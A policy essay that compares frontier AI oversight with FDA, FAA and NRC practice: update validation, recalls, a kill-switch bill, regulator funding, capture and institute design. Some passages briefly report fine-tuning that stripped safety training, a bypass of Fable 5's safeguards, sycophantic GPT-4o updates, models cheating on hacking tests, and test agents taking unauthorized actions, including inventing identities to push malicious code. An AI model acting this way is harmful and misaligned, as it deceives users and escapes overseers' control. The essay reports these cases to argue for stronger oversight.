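Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, used the plan to produce a second version. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

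Version 1 used only the scan. IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined the two models' results. It trained the second model on the patients it had used for version 1. The final test used 300 other patients, of whom 83 had the disease and 217 had other lung conditions.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80 percent of the others. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

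Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease (44.6 percent), and version 1 detected 34 (41.0 percent). Version 2 also correctly cleared 88.0 percent of patients without the disease, up from 86.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, so a 10-point loss was very unlikely. The update therefore passed, although the test did not show that it was better. The software used version 1 for the 29 patients whose lung measurement was missing.

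If a company compared each update only with the previous version, a 10-point allowance would let through five updates that each lost 4 points, leaving the device 20 points worse than the one the FDA authorized. The FDA therefore expects companies to compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version. An AI regulator should expect the same for safeguards, which could otherwise weaken over a year of small updates.

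Fibresolve was an easy case in other ways. It does one job, and doctors could establish the right answer for each patient, usually from lung tissue. A test of 300 prompts would reveal far less about a general-purpose model. A regulator would also have to keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly, so that developers could not train on them.

### When approved products fail

Drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients can also send reports. These reports can reveal harms too rare for trials to detect, but they don't reliably show how common a harm is, because many harms are never reported. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), suggests the FDA's incident database and a similar aviation system as models for AI, but warns that loose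 definitions could lead to too many reports. A useful AI rule would specify which events must be reported, such as a model entering a computer system without permission.

The FDA also relies on studies that companies carry out after approval, and many companies have been slow to finish them. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 follow-up commitments (31 percent) for the new drugs of 2008, according to Moore and Furberg's *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (2014), as cited by Carpenter and Ezell. Until 2007 the FDA could only ask for such commitments. Congress then let it require studies and fine companies that failed to comply (Mezher, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, 2017). Even so, MedShadow's *Required Postmarketing Studies For New Drugs* reports that after five to six years,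 companies had completed only 54 percent of the 614 studies that the agency required in 2009 and 2010.

RAPS's *Study* reports a later result that looks much better. Companies completed the follow-up work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 that had such obligations. But the research counted drugs rather than individual studies, and only 59 of its 370 drugs had any obligations, so it doesn't show how much companies have improved.

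An AI regulator couldn't wait five years, because the model would be obsolete. It could make an approval expire after six months unless the developer had delivered the promised results. It could also refuse to review the developer's next model until it received those results, which would be a strong incentive in an industry that releases new models often.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can in practice reverse its approvals because it has the power to remove a drug from the market. Withdrawal can be slow if the company resists. In 2011 the agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023, after a dispute with the company.

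The FAA can move much faster. It can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft of a type. If the repair needs a new design, the manufacturer must submit one when the FAA asks and then make the details available to all operators. In June 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine in Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people, the agency suspended the model's type certificate and grounded the U.S. fleet for five weeks. It did so before it knew the cause, which was an airline's maintenance method that had cracked the part holding the engine to the wing.

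Nuclear regulators can also order an immediate shutdown. In March 1979 the NRC shut five reactors because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. No pipe had failed. AI evaluators share tests too, so one faulty test could undermine the approval of several models. Findings like UK AISI's discovery that models cheated on hacking exercises should prompt a regulator to review its past approvals.

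### Which changes to an AI model should reopen review

Developers retrain their models, customers fine-tune them, and both connect them to new tools. A regulator can't fully review every change, but some changes shouldn't be treated as routine. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for ordinary customers to remove much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed only ten harmful examples and spent less than 20 cents. A change like that would fall below the EU's computing threshold for modified models.

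The three older systems suggest better tests. An update could go ahead without a new review if the regulator had already approved that type of change and the tests for it, and the results stayed close to those of both the original and the latest version. Review should reopen if a change created a new way to cause serious harm, as under the NRC's fifth question, or undermined an assumption behind the approval, as under the FAA's rule. It should also reopen if the developer wanted to change the tests. In another of the FDA's examples, a planned update to ventilator software needs a new application because the maker could not establish the right answers by the method it had promised.

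| Change | Could be cleared in advance | Should reopen review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the developer | Dangerous abilities and safeguards stay within set limits | The model gains a new dangerous ability, or the developer changes the tests |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | It happens on the developer's servers, and the result passes the safeguard tests | The customer wants safeguards removed or a copy of the weights |
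| New tools | The tool is of an approved type, with the same permissions | The tool gives the model a new way to act, such as running laboratory equipment |
| Safeguards | The developer adds or tightens them | The developer removes or loosens them |
| Access | More customers use the model on the same terms | The developer publishes the weights, or opens a restricted model to everyone |

Replacing the underlying model should always count as creating a new product. The FDA's plans have the same limit. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not allow "unrestricted model replacement" or new intended uses.

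A company that wants to fit new equipment to another manufacturer's airplane can apply for a supplemental type certificate, for which it must show that the changed airplane still meets the rules. Similarly, a business that builds a powerful hacking agent from another developer's model could need its own approval. For the many thousands of ordinary customers who fine-tune models, it would be more practical to require the developer to test each fine-tuned version automatically before running it on its servers.

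Developers would do most of this screening themselves, so some would make the mistake that Edison made at San Onofre. A rule like the NRC's, which requires plants to keep a written reason for every change, would give inspectors a record to check. A report every 24 months would be too infrequent to be useful for AI, but it seems manageable for developers to submit a monthly list of changes and for the regulator to rerun the tests on a random sample of them.

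### Recalling hosted models and published weights

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so it can stop serving the model to customers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, but the company found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

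Anthropic in effect recalled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when it suspended both models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Roll Call reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic restored both models later that month, after the department lifted the controls.

Suddenly recalling a model can cause harm because a hospital or a bank may depend on it, whereas a grounded airplane is at least safe. The regulator should be able to order milder measures, such as turning off a tool or returning to an earlier version, and developers should keep an approved version ready. In its guidance, the FDA suggests that device makers consider a plan for rolling back updates.

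None of this works once other people have a model's weights. A published model is a file that runs without contacting the developer, and anyone who has it can copy it. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta's requests to remove copies did not stop them from spreading. Inspectors tracked down Elixir Sulfanilamide by following sales slips, and airworthiness directives work because the FAA has a register of aircraft, but nobody keeps a register of downloaded models.

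After a model's weights are published, the government could still ask websites to remove them and cloud companies to refuse to run the model. The largest models need expensive hardware, so this might stop some users, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group. It would often be more useful to warn likely victims and help them fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer may not know that anyone has them. In both cases, whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

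An AI regulator should therefore require separate approval before a developer publishes a model's weights. It could require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months first, while a recall is still possible. It should also judge the model as if its safeguards had been removed. These requirements would delay the researchers and small companies that benefit from open models, so they make sense only for models with seriously dangerous abilities.

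### The shutdown bill of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call reports that under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or otherwise limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Fines could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that disobeyed an order. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

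The larger fine might work. It could reach 200 times the minimum daily penalty in Senator Warner's July bill, or about $600 million a month. The order resembles grounding an aircraft, and the bill would give the government a clearer legal basis than the export controls it used against Anthropic. But the bill would not require approval before release, and Homeland Security could respond to an emergency only after finding out about it. The bill would work much better alongside a duty to report incidents within hours.

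Regulators could require a shutdown switch for AI without adopting the rest of an approval regime, since a developer can build and test a switch for a model it hosts. Reactor operators regularly test the equipment that shuts down their reactors, and AI developers should have to hold similar drills. The drills should cover an agent working on other people's computers, because turning off the model's servers would stop the agent but leave behind any programs it had installed. If the agent had copied the model's weights to a machine outside the company, the switch would not stop that copy.

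## Staff, funding and independence

Checking updates, rerunning tests and inspecting shutdown drills take staff, and CAISSI can afford very few. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The FAA's certification service gets nearly 40 times as much as CAISSI, and the FDA's drug reviewers get more than 170 times as much.

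### Budgets and caseloads

The FDA spent $1.76 billion on reviewing new drugs and biological products in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. That paid for 5,153 staff-years, 3,487 of them in the drug center. Companies filed 157 original applications that year, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. The average of $11 million and 33 staff-years per application overstates the effort, because the same people also handled about 3,800 other submissions, mostly for manufacturing changes, and oversaw trials of drugs still in development.

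The NRC has $971 million and 2,802 staff for fiscal 2026, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. About 1,380 staff work on operating reactors, or 14 to 15 for each of the country's roughly 95. Another 317, with $91 million, work on new reactors.

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service has $379 million this year, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter*. The service is part of an aviation safety organization that employed 7,477 people in January, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan*. It receives few all-new airliner designs in a decade, but it also deals with engines, small aircraft, modifications and defects found in service. It leaves many findings to company staff.

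| Body | Money per year | Multiple of CAISSI's budget | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs and biological products | $1.76 billion | 176 | 157 new applications and about 3,800 other submissions |
| NRC | $971 million | 97 | About 95 operating reactors, new reactors and nuclear materials |
| FAA Aircraft Certification Service | $379 million | 38 | Designs of aircraft, engines and parts, and the factories that make them |
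| UK AISI | About $80 million | 8 | Frontier models, by agreement |
| CAISSI | $10 million | 1 | Frontier models, by agreement, and foreign open-weight models |

The FDA and the NRC each spend about $340,000 to $350,000 per staff-year, including rent, computers and contractors. At that rate, CAISI's budget would support about 29 people. If five frontier developers each released four models a year, the institute would have $500,000 to spend on each model. A reactor design review of average length costs $57 million, nearly six times the institute's annual budget.

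Khan thinks the main constraint is expert pay, since testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Developers can offer salaries that a government laboratory can't match. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the institute, only slightly more than Britain already spends on a body that doesn't issue licenses. That budget would support about 290 people at the FDA's cost per head, and fewer at the salaries AI researchers expect. A regulator would also need inspectors, lawyers and people to write its decisions.

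### What drug companies pay for

In 1992, after years of complaints about delay, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. Congress has renewed the fees every five years, and the present program ends in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates commitments with the industry and consults patients, consumer groups and doctors.

Each year the FDA calculates how much it needs to collect in user fees by adjusting the previous year's total for inflation and workload. The starting figure for fiscal 2027 is $1.515 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA aims to raise 20 percent of the total from new applications and 80 percent from annual charges on drugs it has already approved. It sets each fee by dividing that share by the number of payments it expects.

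For fiscal 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data, or half that without, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. The FDA refunds 75 percent of the application fee if it finds the application too incomplete to review, but nothing if it reviews the drug and turns it down. The company can usually resubmit a rejected application without paying again. Small companies can get a waiver for their first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. In fiscal 2025, these exceptions covered the equivalent of 51 full applications, compared with 68 that paid.

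In return, the FDA commits to its six-month and ten-month targets for decisions. A refusal counts as a decision, so the company pays for a timely answer rather than an approval. The FDA met all ten of its review targets for submissions from fiscal 2024. By the end of September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal 2025.

The fees drug companies pay the FDA go into a common pool, so no reviewer's salary depends on one company's application. Approving more drugs doesn't enlarge the pool much, because the FDA divides a preset total among the products on sale. Congress also has to keep contributing, because the FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on reviews ($288 million in fiscal 2025). Even so, fees covered 77 percent of the cost of review that year, and losing them would cripple the program. That gives the industry some leverage every five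 years, when the FDA needs a new fee agreement with it.

### Whether fees speed review or bend it

The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had risen from 3.1 to 3.5 percent, a difference of a few drugs. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

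The argument that fees distort decisions rests mainly on the FDA's review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems.

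A publicly funded agency with the same deadlines might well make the same mistakes. In an earlier study, from 2003, Carpenter's group found that review times fell mainly because the FDA had more staff, whoever paid for them. Together, these studies suggest that extra funding speeds up reviews fairly safely and that rigid deadlines are riskier. An AI regulator could accept fees without promising the payers a decision by a fixed date, or at least keep the right to extend a review when it finds something alarming.

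Fees can also distort what an agency works on. For the first decade of its user fees, the FDA could spend them only on work connected with approval, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. The GAO found that the agency's other programs got a shrinking share of its money and staff. An AI law should let the regulator spend fees on monitoring and incidents from the start, because a model's users may discover dangers that testers missed.

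Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, from the industry. This year, fees will cover $819 million of its $971 million budget. The agency bills applicants for its staff's time and charges plant operators an annual fee. Billing for time makes slow reviews more expensive for applicants, which is hard on start-ups, and gives the agency little financial reason to work faster.

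### What a fee on frontier developers would raise

Suppose that five developers each submit four models a year and keep six approved models on sale, and that Congress copies the FDA's rates for 2027.

- Submissions: 20 × $4.6 million = $92 million
- Annual charges: 30 × $0.417 million = $12.5 million
- Total: about $104 million a year

That is ten times CAISSI's present budget and close to what the June draft bill implied, but nearly nine-tenths would come from submission fees. If each developer submitted two models instead of four, the total would fall to about $58 million, although the regulator would still need its biologists and security engineers. The FDA has faced a milder form of this problem. In fiscal 2024 its application fees brought in 25 percent less than the agency had estimated, but its total income was almost exactly as planned because annual charges made up the difference.

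An AI regulator would do better to copy the FDA's 80/20 split. To raise $100 million that way, each of the five developers would pay $16 million a year plus $1 million for each model, for a total of $20 million each. That is about 0.6 percent of AI development spending for a company that just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier ($10 billion over three years), but 6 percent for one at the bottom of the next tier ($1 billion over three years). The fee should therefore rise with a developer's size.

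With only five developers paying fees, any one of them could put a fifth of the regulator's fee income at risk by threatening to stop releasing models in the United States. Congress could weaken that threat by guaranteeing a minimum of public money, as it does for the FDA, and by letting the regulator keep a reserve from year to year. The FDA ended fiscal 2025 with enough spare fee money for about 11 weeks of work.

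### Capture without fees

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. Industry fees are one possible cause, though perhaps not the main one. The FAA funds certification mostly from taxes, yet it left much of the evaluation of the 737 MAX to Boeing, whose engineers knew the airplane better.

The prospect of industry jobs can also weaken a regulator's independence. FDA staff regularly leave for industry, universities or other agencies, according to the Pink Sheet's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees*. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who later became an FDA official, traced 26 cancer drug reviewers who had left the agency and found that 15 had gone on to work or consult for drug companies. That doesn't prove the reviewers had been lenient, since a company might equally want to hire someone who knew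 how to find fault.

Khan considers staff movement between regulators and developers almost unavoidable in AI, where most of the experts work for developers. She recommends rules on recusal and conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before people switch. She is more worried about who designs the measurements. If developers shape the test that defines a dangerous model, they largely decide what the law means, however neutral its wording. She proposes that the public body take developers' technical advice but publish the methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep control of the final text.

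### Separating promotion from regulation

The Atomic Energy Commission had a more basic conflict, because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In the early 1970s, tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. Public hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the commission's own experts also doubted its cooling rules. When Congress split the commission in 1974, the NRC took over the licensing boards and the reactor safeguards committee. Nuclear power development went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

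Until 1996, the FAA also had to both promote aviation and regulate its safety. That May, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard, and critics accused the agency of protecting a fast-growing airline. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce that October, but the legislators who wrote the final text said they meant mainly to reassure the public and did not expect the agency to change how it worked. The 737 MAX crashes came two decades later. Deleting a duty from a statute does much less than moving it to a separate agency, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974, because the move changes who employs the staff and what advances their careers.

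CAISI sits in a department whose job is to help American business, and it has a duty of its own to oppose foreign regulation. That is tolerable in an adviser, but a developer's foreign rival or a victim of a model's failure would have good reason to distrust a licensing decision from the same office.

### The NRC since 2025

Congress designed the NRC to limit presidents' control over it. It has up to five commissioners, who serve five-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

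In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. His order that May, which set deadlines for licensing, also called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, a reorganization and staff cuts. It aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, who said the president had given no cause.

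The NRC now describes itself, in its latest budget request, as "implementing the Administration's agenda" and lists deregulation among its priorities. It proposes cutting staff by 7 percent in fiscal 2027, to 18 percent below the 2018 level, and attributes the reduction partly to greater efficiency. Congress had started part of this shift with a 2024 law, which led the NRC to adopt a new mission statement in January 2025, the month Trump took office. The new statement includes "enabling" the use of nuclear energy as well as protecting the public.

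The changes have sped up some of the NRC's work. A speaker at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to examine NRC's proposed FY 2027 budget* (2026) praised the agency for its fastest-ever second renewal of a reactor license, completed in nearly half the usual time and at nearly half the usual cost. An agency can speed up license renewals for familiar plants without lowering its standards. The harder test will come when the NRC's engineers have doubts about a new reactor that the White House wants built, because commissioners will have to vote on it knowing that Hanson was fired.

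### Pressure on the FDA

The FDA has never had much independence. The president can fire its commissioner at will, and a cabinet secretary can overrule the agency. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, blocked the FDA from letting girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed the decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The judge could do so because the FDA had a scientific record to compare with her decision.

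Recent pressure on the FDA has been heavier. In March 2025 Peter Marks, its top vaccine regulator, resigned after officials told him to leave or be fired. That June the agency announced vouchers that promise a review in one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities, which later included lower prices. In November Eli Lilly received a voucher for its obesity pill on the day it announced a pricing agreement with the White House. The drug still had to pass review, but how soon a company got that review now depended partly on a bargain with politicians. An AI regulator could face the same pressure, since a president might want something from a developer whose model was waiting for approval.

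### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has fewer protections than either agency. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News reported in November that the institute still had no permanent director and had not resumed publication.

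Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account from The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute.

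Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. That fear is hard to dismiss because, with publication halted, outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the White House did about it. The opposing argument is that closeness to the president could bring the institute influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

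For an adviser, that argument has some force. A warning about a dangerous model is useless if it is still at the Commerce Department when the White House decides what to do, and CAISI's funding of $10 million a year suggests that distance from the White House has not served it well. Reporting informally to the president's staff would be a bad arrangement for a regulator, because officials with the power to refuse a model could punish one company and spare another without leaving a record of why. An adviser with influence in the White House could still publish its test results. The government's car-safety agency also answers to a cabinet secretary, and it publishes its crash tests.

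### Protections that need a statute

The Commerce Department could fix some of these problems immediately by publishing evaluations again, dropping the task of fighting foreign regulation, adopting stricter recusal rules and logging White House contacts about particular models. A later secretary could undo these changes just as quickly, so they would be most useful as a trial of rules that Congress might adopt.

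Congress would have to pass a law before the institute could charge developers a compulsory fee. Unless the law let the institute keep the money, it would generally have to go to the Treasury. Congress should also establish the institute in law, so that a secretary can't remake it just by announcing a change, and place any licensing work it may get outside the office that promotes American AI.

A duty to publish also needs a statute. The law could set a deadline for releasing each evaluation, allow redactions for classified methods and trade secrets, and require written reasons whenever a political official overrules the technical staff. A court could enforce those rules, as one did against Sebelius, and a developer who suspected favoritism could cite them.

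Protecting the institute's head from dismissal is less promising. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In May 2025 it let Trump keep members of two federal boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Hanson also lost his seat at the NRC despite legal protection from dismissal. The reactor safeguards committee, which the law makes permanent, has fared better.

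## Whether an AI institute should become the regulator or advise one

Even if legislators protected an AI institute's staff and publications by law, they would still have to decide its role. They could give it the power to refuse approval for a model, keep it as technical adviser to a separate regulator, or leave cooperation with it voluntary and rely on other laws to restrain developers. Britain is debating this most openly, because UK AISI is good enough at testing to be a plausible regulator and some of its supporters think becoming one would ruin it.

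### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model in two months. The developer's tests suggest the model doesn't give a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus, but government testers find that it does.

If the institute is the regulator, the developer has to give it the test results and access to the model. Its staff rerun some of the tests, add their own and find the problem. Its head then refuses the launch, or allows it with a stronger filter on biology questions, and has to defend the decision to legislators and perhaps to a judge. The FDA, FAA and NRC all work roughly this way, with technical staff and decision makers in one agency.

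If the institute is an adviser, the developer applies to a separate regulator, which asks the institute to test the model. The institute reports in writing what the model can do. The regulator then hears the developer's reply, decides on the application, and answers to legislators and the courts for its decision. The institute is responsible only for the quality of its tests.

If testing stays voluntary, the developer agrees to give the institute access to its model, hears about the problem and decides for itself whether to launch. Officials can intervene only if some other law applies, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. If the model later helps someone start an outbreak, the developer may have to answer in court, and ministers would have to explain why they had no power to act on a danger they knew about.

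France separated nuclear safety advice from regulation for about two decades. One public body, the IRSN, did research and assessed reactor safety, and another, the ASN, made the decisions. In January 2025 the government merged them. Supporters expected quicker decisions, while many IRSN staff feared that experts would speak less freely inside the body that had to decide. It is too early to know who was right, but the merger suggests that having two bodies slows decisions, and an AI regulator would have little time.

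### Would companies stop sharing?

The main argument for keeping the roles apart is that enforcement powers would undermine an institute's position as a trusted technical partner. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, recommends making UK AISI an independent body in law but not a regulator. The paper's model is the National Data Guardian, who advises the English health system on patient data while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law.

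Developers would share less with an institute that could block a launch. A developer might lose months of sales by showing it an early, worrying result, whereas an institute that only advised would give free expert help. The developer's lawyers would therefore want to check every message, and the institute would get little beyond the documents the law required. The institute's research would suffer too, partly because its scientists learn a lot from unguarded conversations and partly because ruling on individual models would take time they now spend improving the tests.

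UK AISI's record somewhat supports this argument. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. Its author, who holds a Google policy fellowship, thinks that hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped the institute win the companies' trust.

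Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), adds that the case for separation is stronger if the Trump administration treats foreign regulation of American models as overreach. It suggests that the best option may be an independent regulator, with UK AISI as a separate source of expertise.

However, Mökander and colleagues compare UK AISI with respected laboratories such as NIST, and offer no evidence that companies tell regulators less. Companies may also become less willing to cooperate with the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that its early access to models has been under threat. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that access could get worse, because once the institute has told a company about a danger, someone the model harms can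 argue that the company was negligent to release it. As models become more dangerous, developers may therefore prefer not to ask the institute about them.

### What older regulators and investigators learn

Drug companies give the FDA their most valuable secrets, including results that hurt their case, because they can't get approval otherwise. Sharing them is fairly safe because the law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets. A regulator's power to refuse approval therefore doesn't stop companies from supplying documents that the law requires. But that power is less effective at getting companies to share private doubts. Boeing, for example, kept quiet about its test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator.

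Aviation also provides the best evidence for the trust argument. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who admitted to mistakes. Pilots were still wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and has received well over a million reports.

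The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't fine anyone or ground an airplane. It sends recommendations to the FAA, and the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days. People suing for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information from investigators.

Even so, the NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, so it doesn't have to rely on goodwill. It sometimes needs pressure to get information. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later the board's chair told senators that Boeing still had not named the workers on the team that handled such panels. Boeing supplied the names that day.

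Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is closer to what Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman have in mind. It belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organizations that hackers have attacked, and leaves enforcement to regulators. In 2023 it agreed with the Information Commissioner's Office not to pass on an organization's confidential information without consent. The Commissioner's Office said it might reduce penalties for organizations that had worked with the NCSC. Companies still have to report serious breaches to regulators, so the NCSC's voluntary work depends on duties that other bodies enforce. British AI developers have no comparable duty to report a dangerous test result.

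These cases weaken the claim that an institute has to choose between trust and legal power. The NTSB can compel evidence but cannot punish, and Parliament could give UK AISI the same combination. Developers would have to give the institute their models and test results, and a separate regulator would decide how to act on the findings.

Parliament would also need rules on what the two bodies could tell each other. Ritchie proposes strict limits and says Britain solved a similar problem in financial services decades ago, but that precedent also shows how separate bodies can lack clear leadership in a crisis. In the late 1990s the government moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a separate regulator. MPs found that the Bank, the regulator and the Treasury had no clear leader when customers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in 2007, and the government later moved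 supervision back to the Bank. An AI law could protect ordinary research conversations but require UK AISI to report any serious danger to the regulator.

If UK AISI became the regulator, it would have to judge whether its own laboratory was safe, which is another reason to separate the roles and one that the debate about trust mostly leaves out. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 122 runs of the institute's own cyber tests in the summer of 2026, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. Congress made a similar separation in 1974, when it took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department because the board had to investigate accidents in industries that the department regulated.

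### The Ada Lovelace proposal and the British government

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for a dedicated UK regulator for AI developers. The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when someone identified a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute praised UK AISI's technical ability but saw a gap between finding risks and preventing them, because UK AISI depends on cooperation and has no link to enforcement.

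The proposal partly answers questions the group put to ministers a year earlier, when it wanted AI brought into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals. Those questions included who decides what "safe" means and how the government would know that a system was safe to deploy (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). A power to set release conditions amounts to approval regulation only if the developer must wait for the conditions before launching.

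In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That September, the Tony Blair Institute cited press reports that a planned bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers, but neither change has happened.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing before Parliament on July 8, 2026. He pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave UK AISI early access to their main models, but he didn't rule out a law. He sounded firmer in an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), in which he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave UK AISI a leading role in shaping international technical standards. *UK wants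 to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

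In November a committee of MPs asked for much more. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require safety evidence before release, or halt deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety, as they do in the virus example. It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, with advice from researchers. That is closer to the adviser design than to a UK AISI with its own veto.

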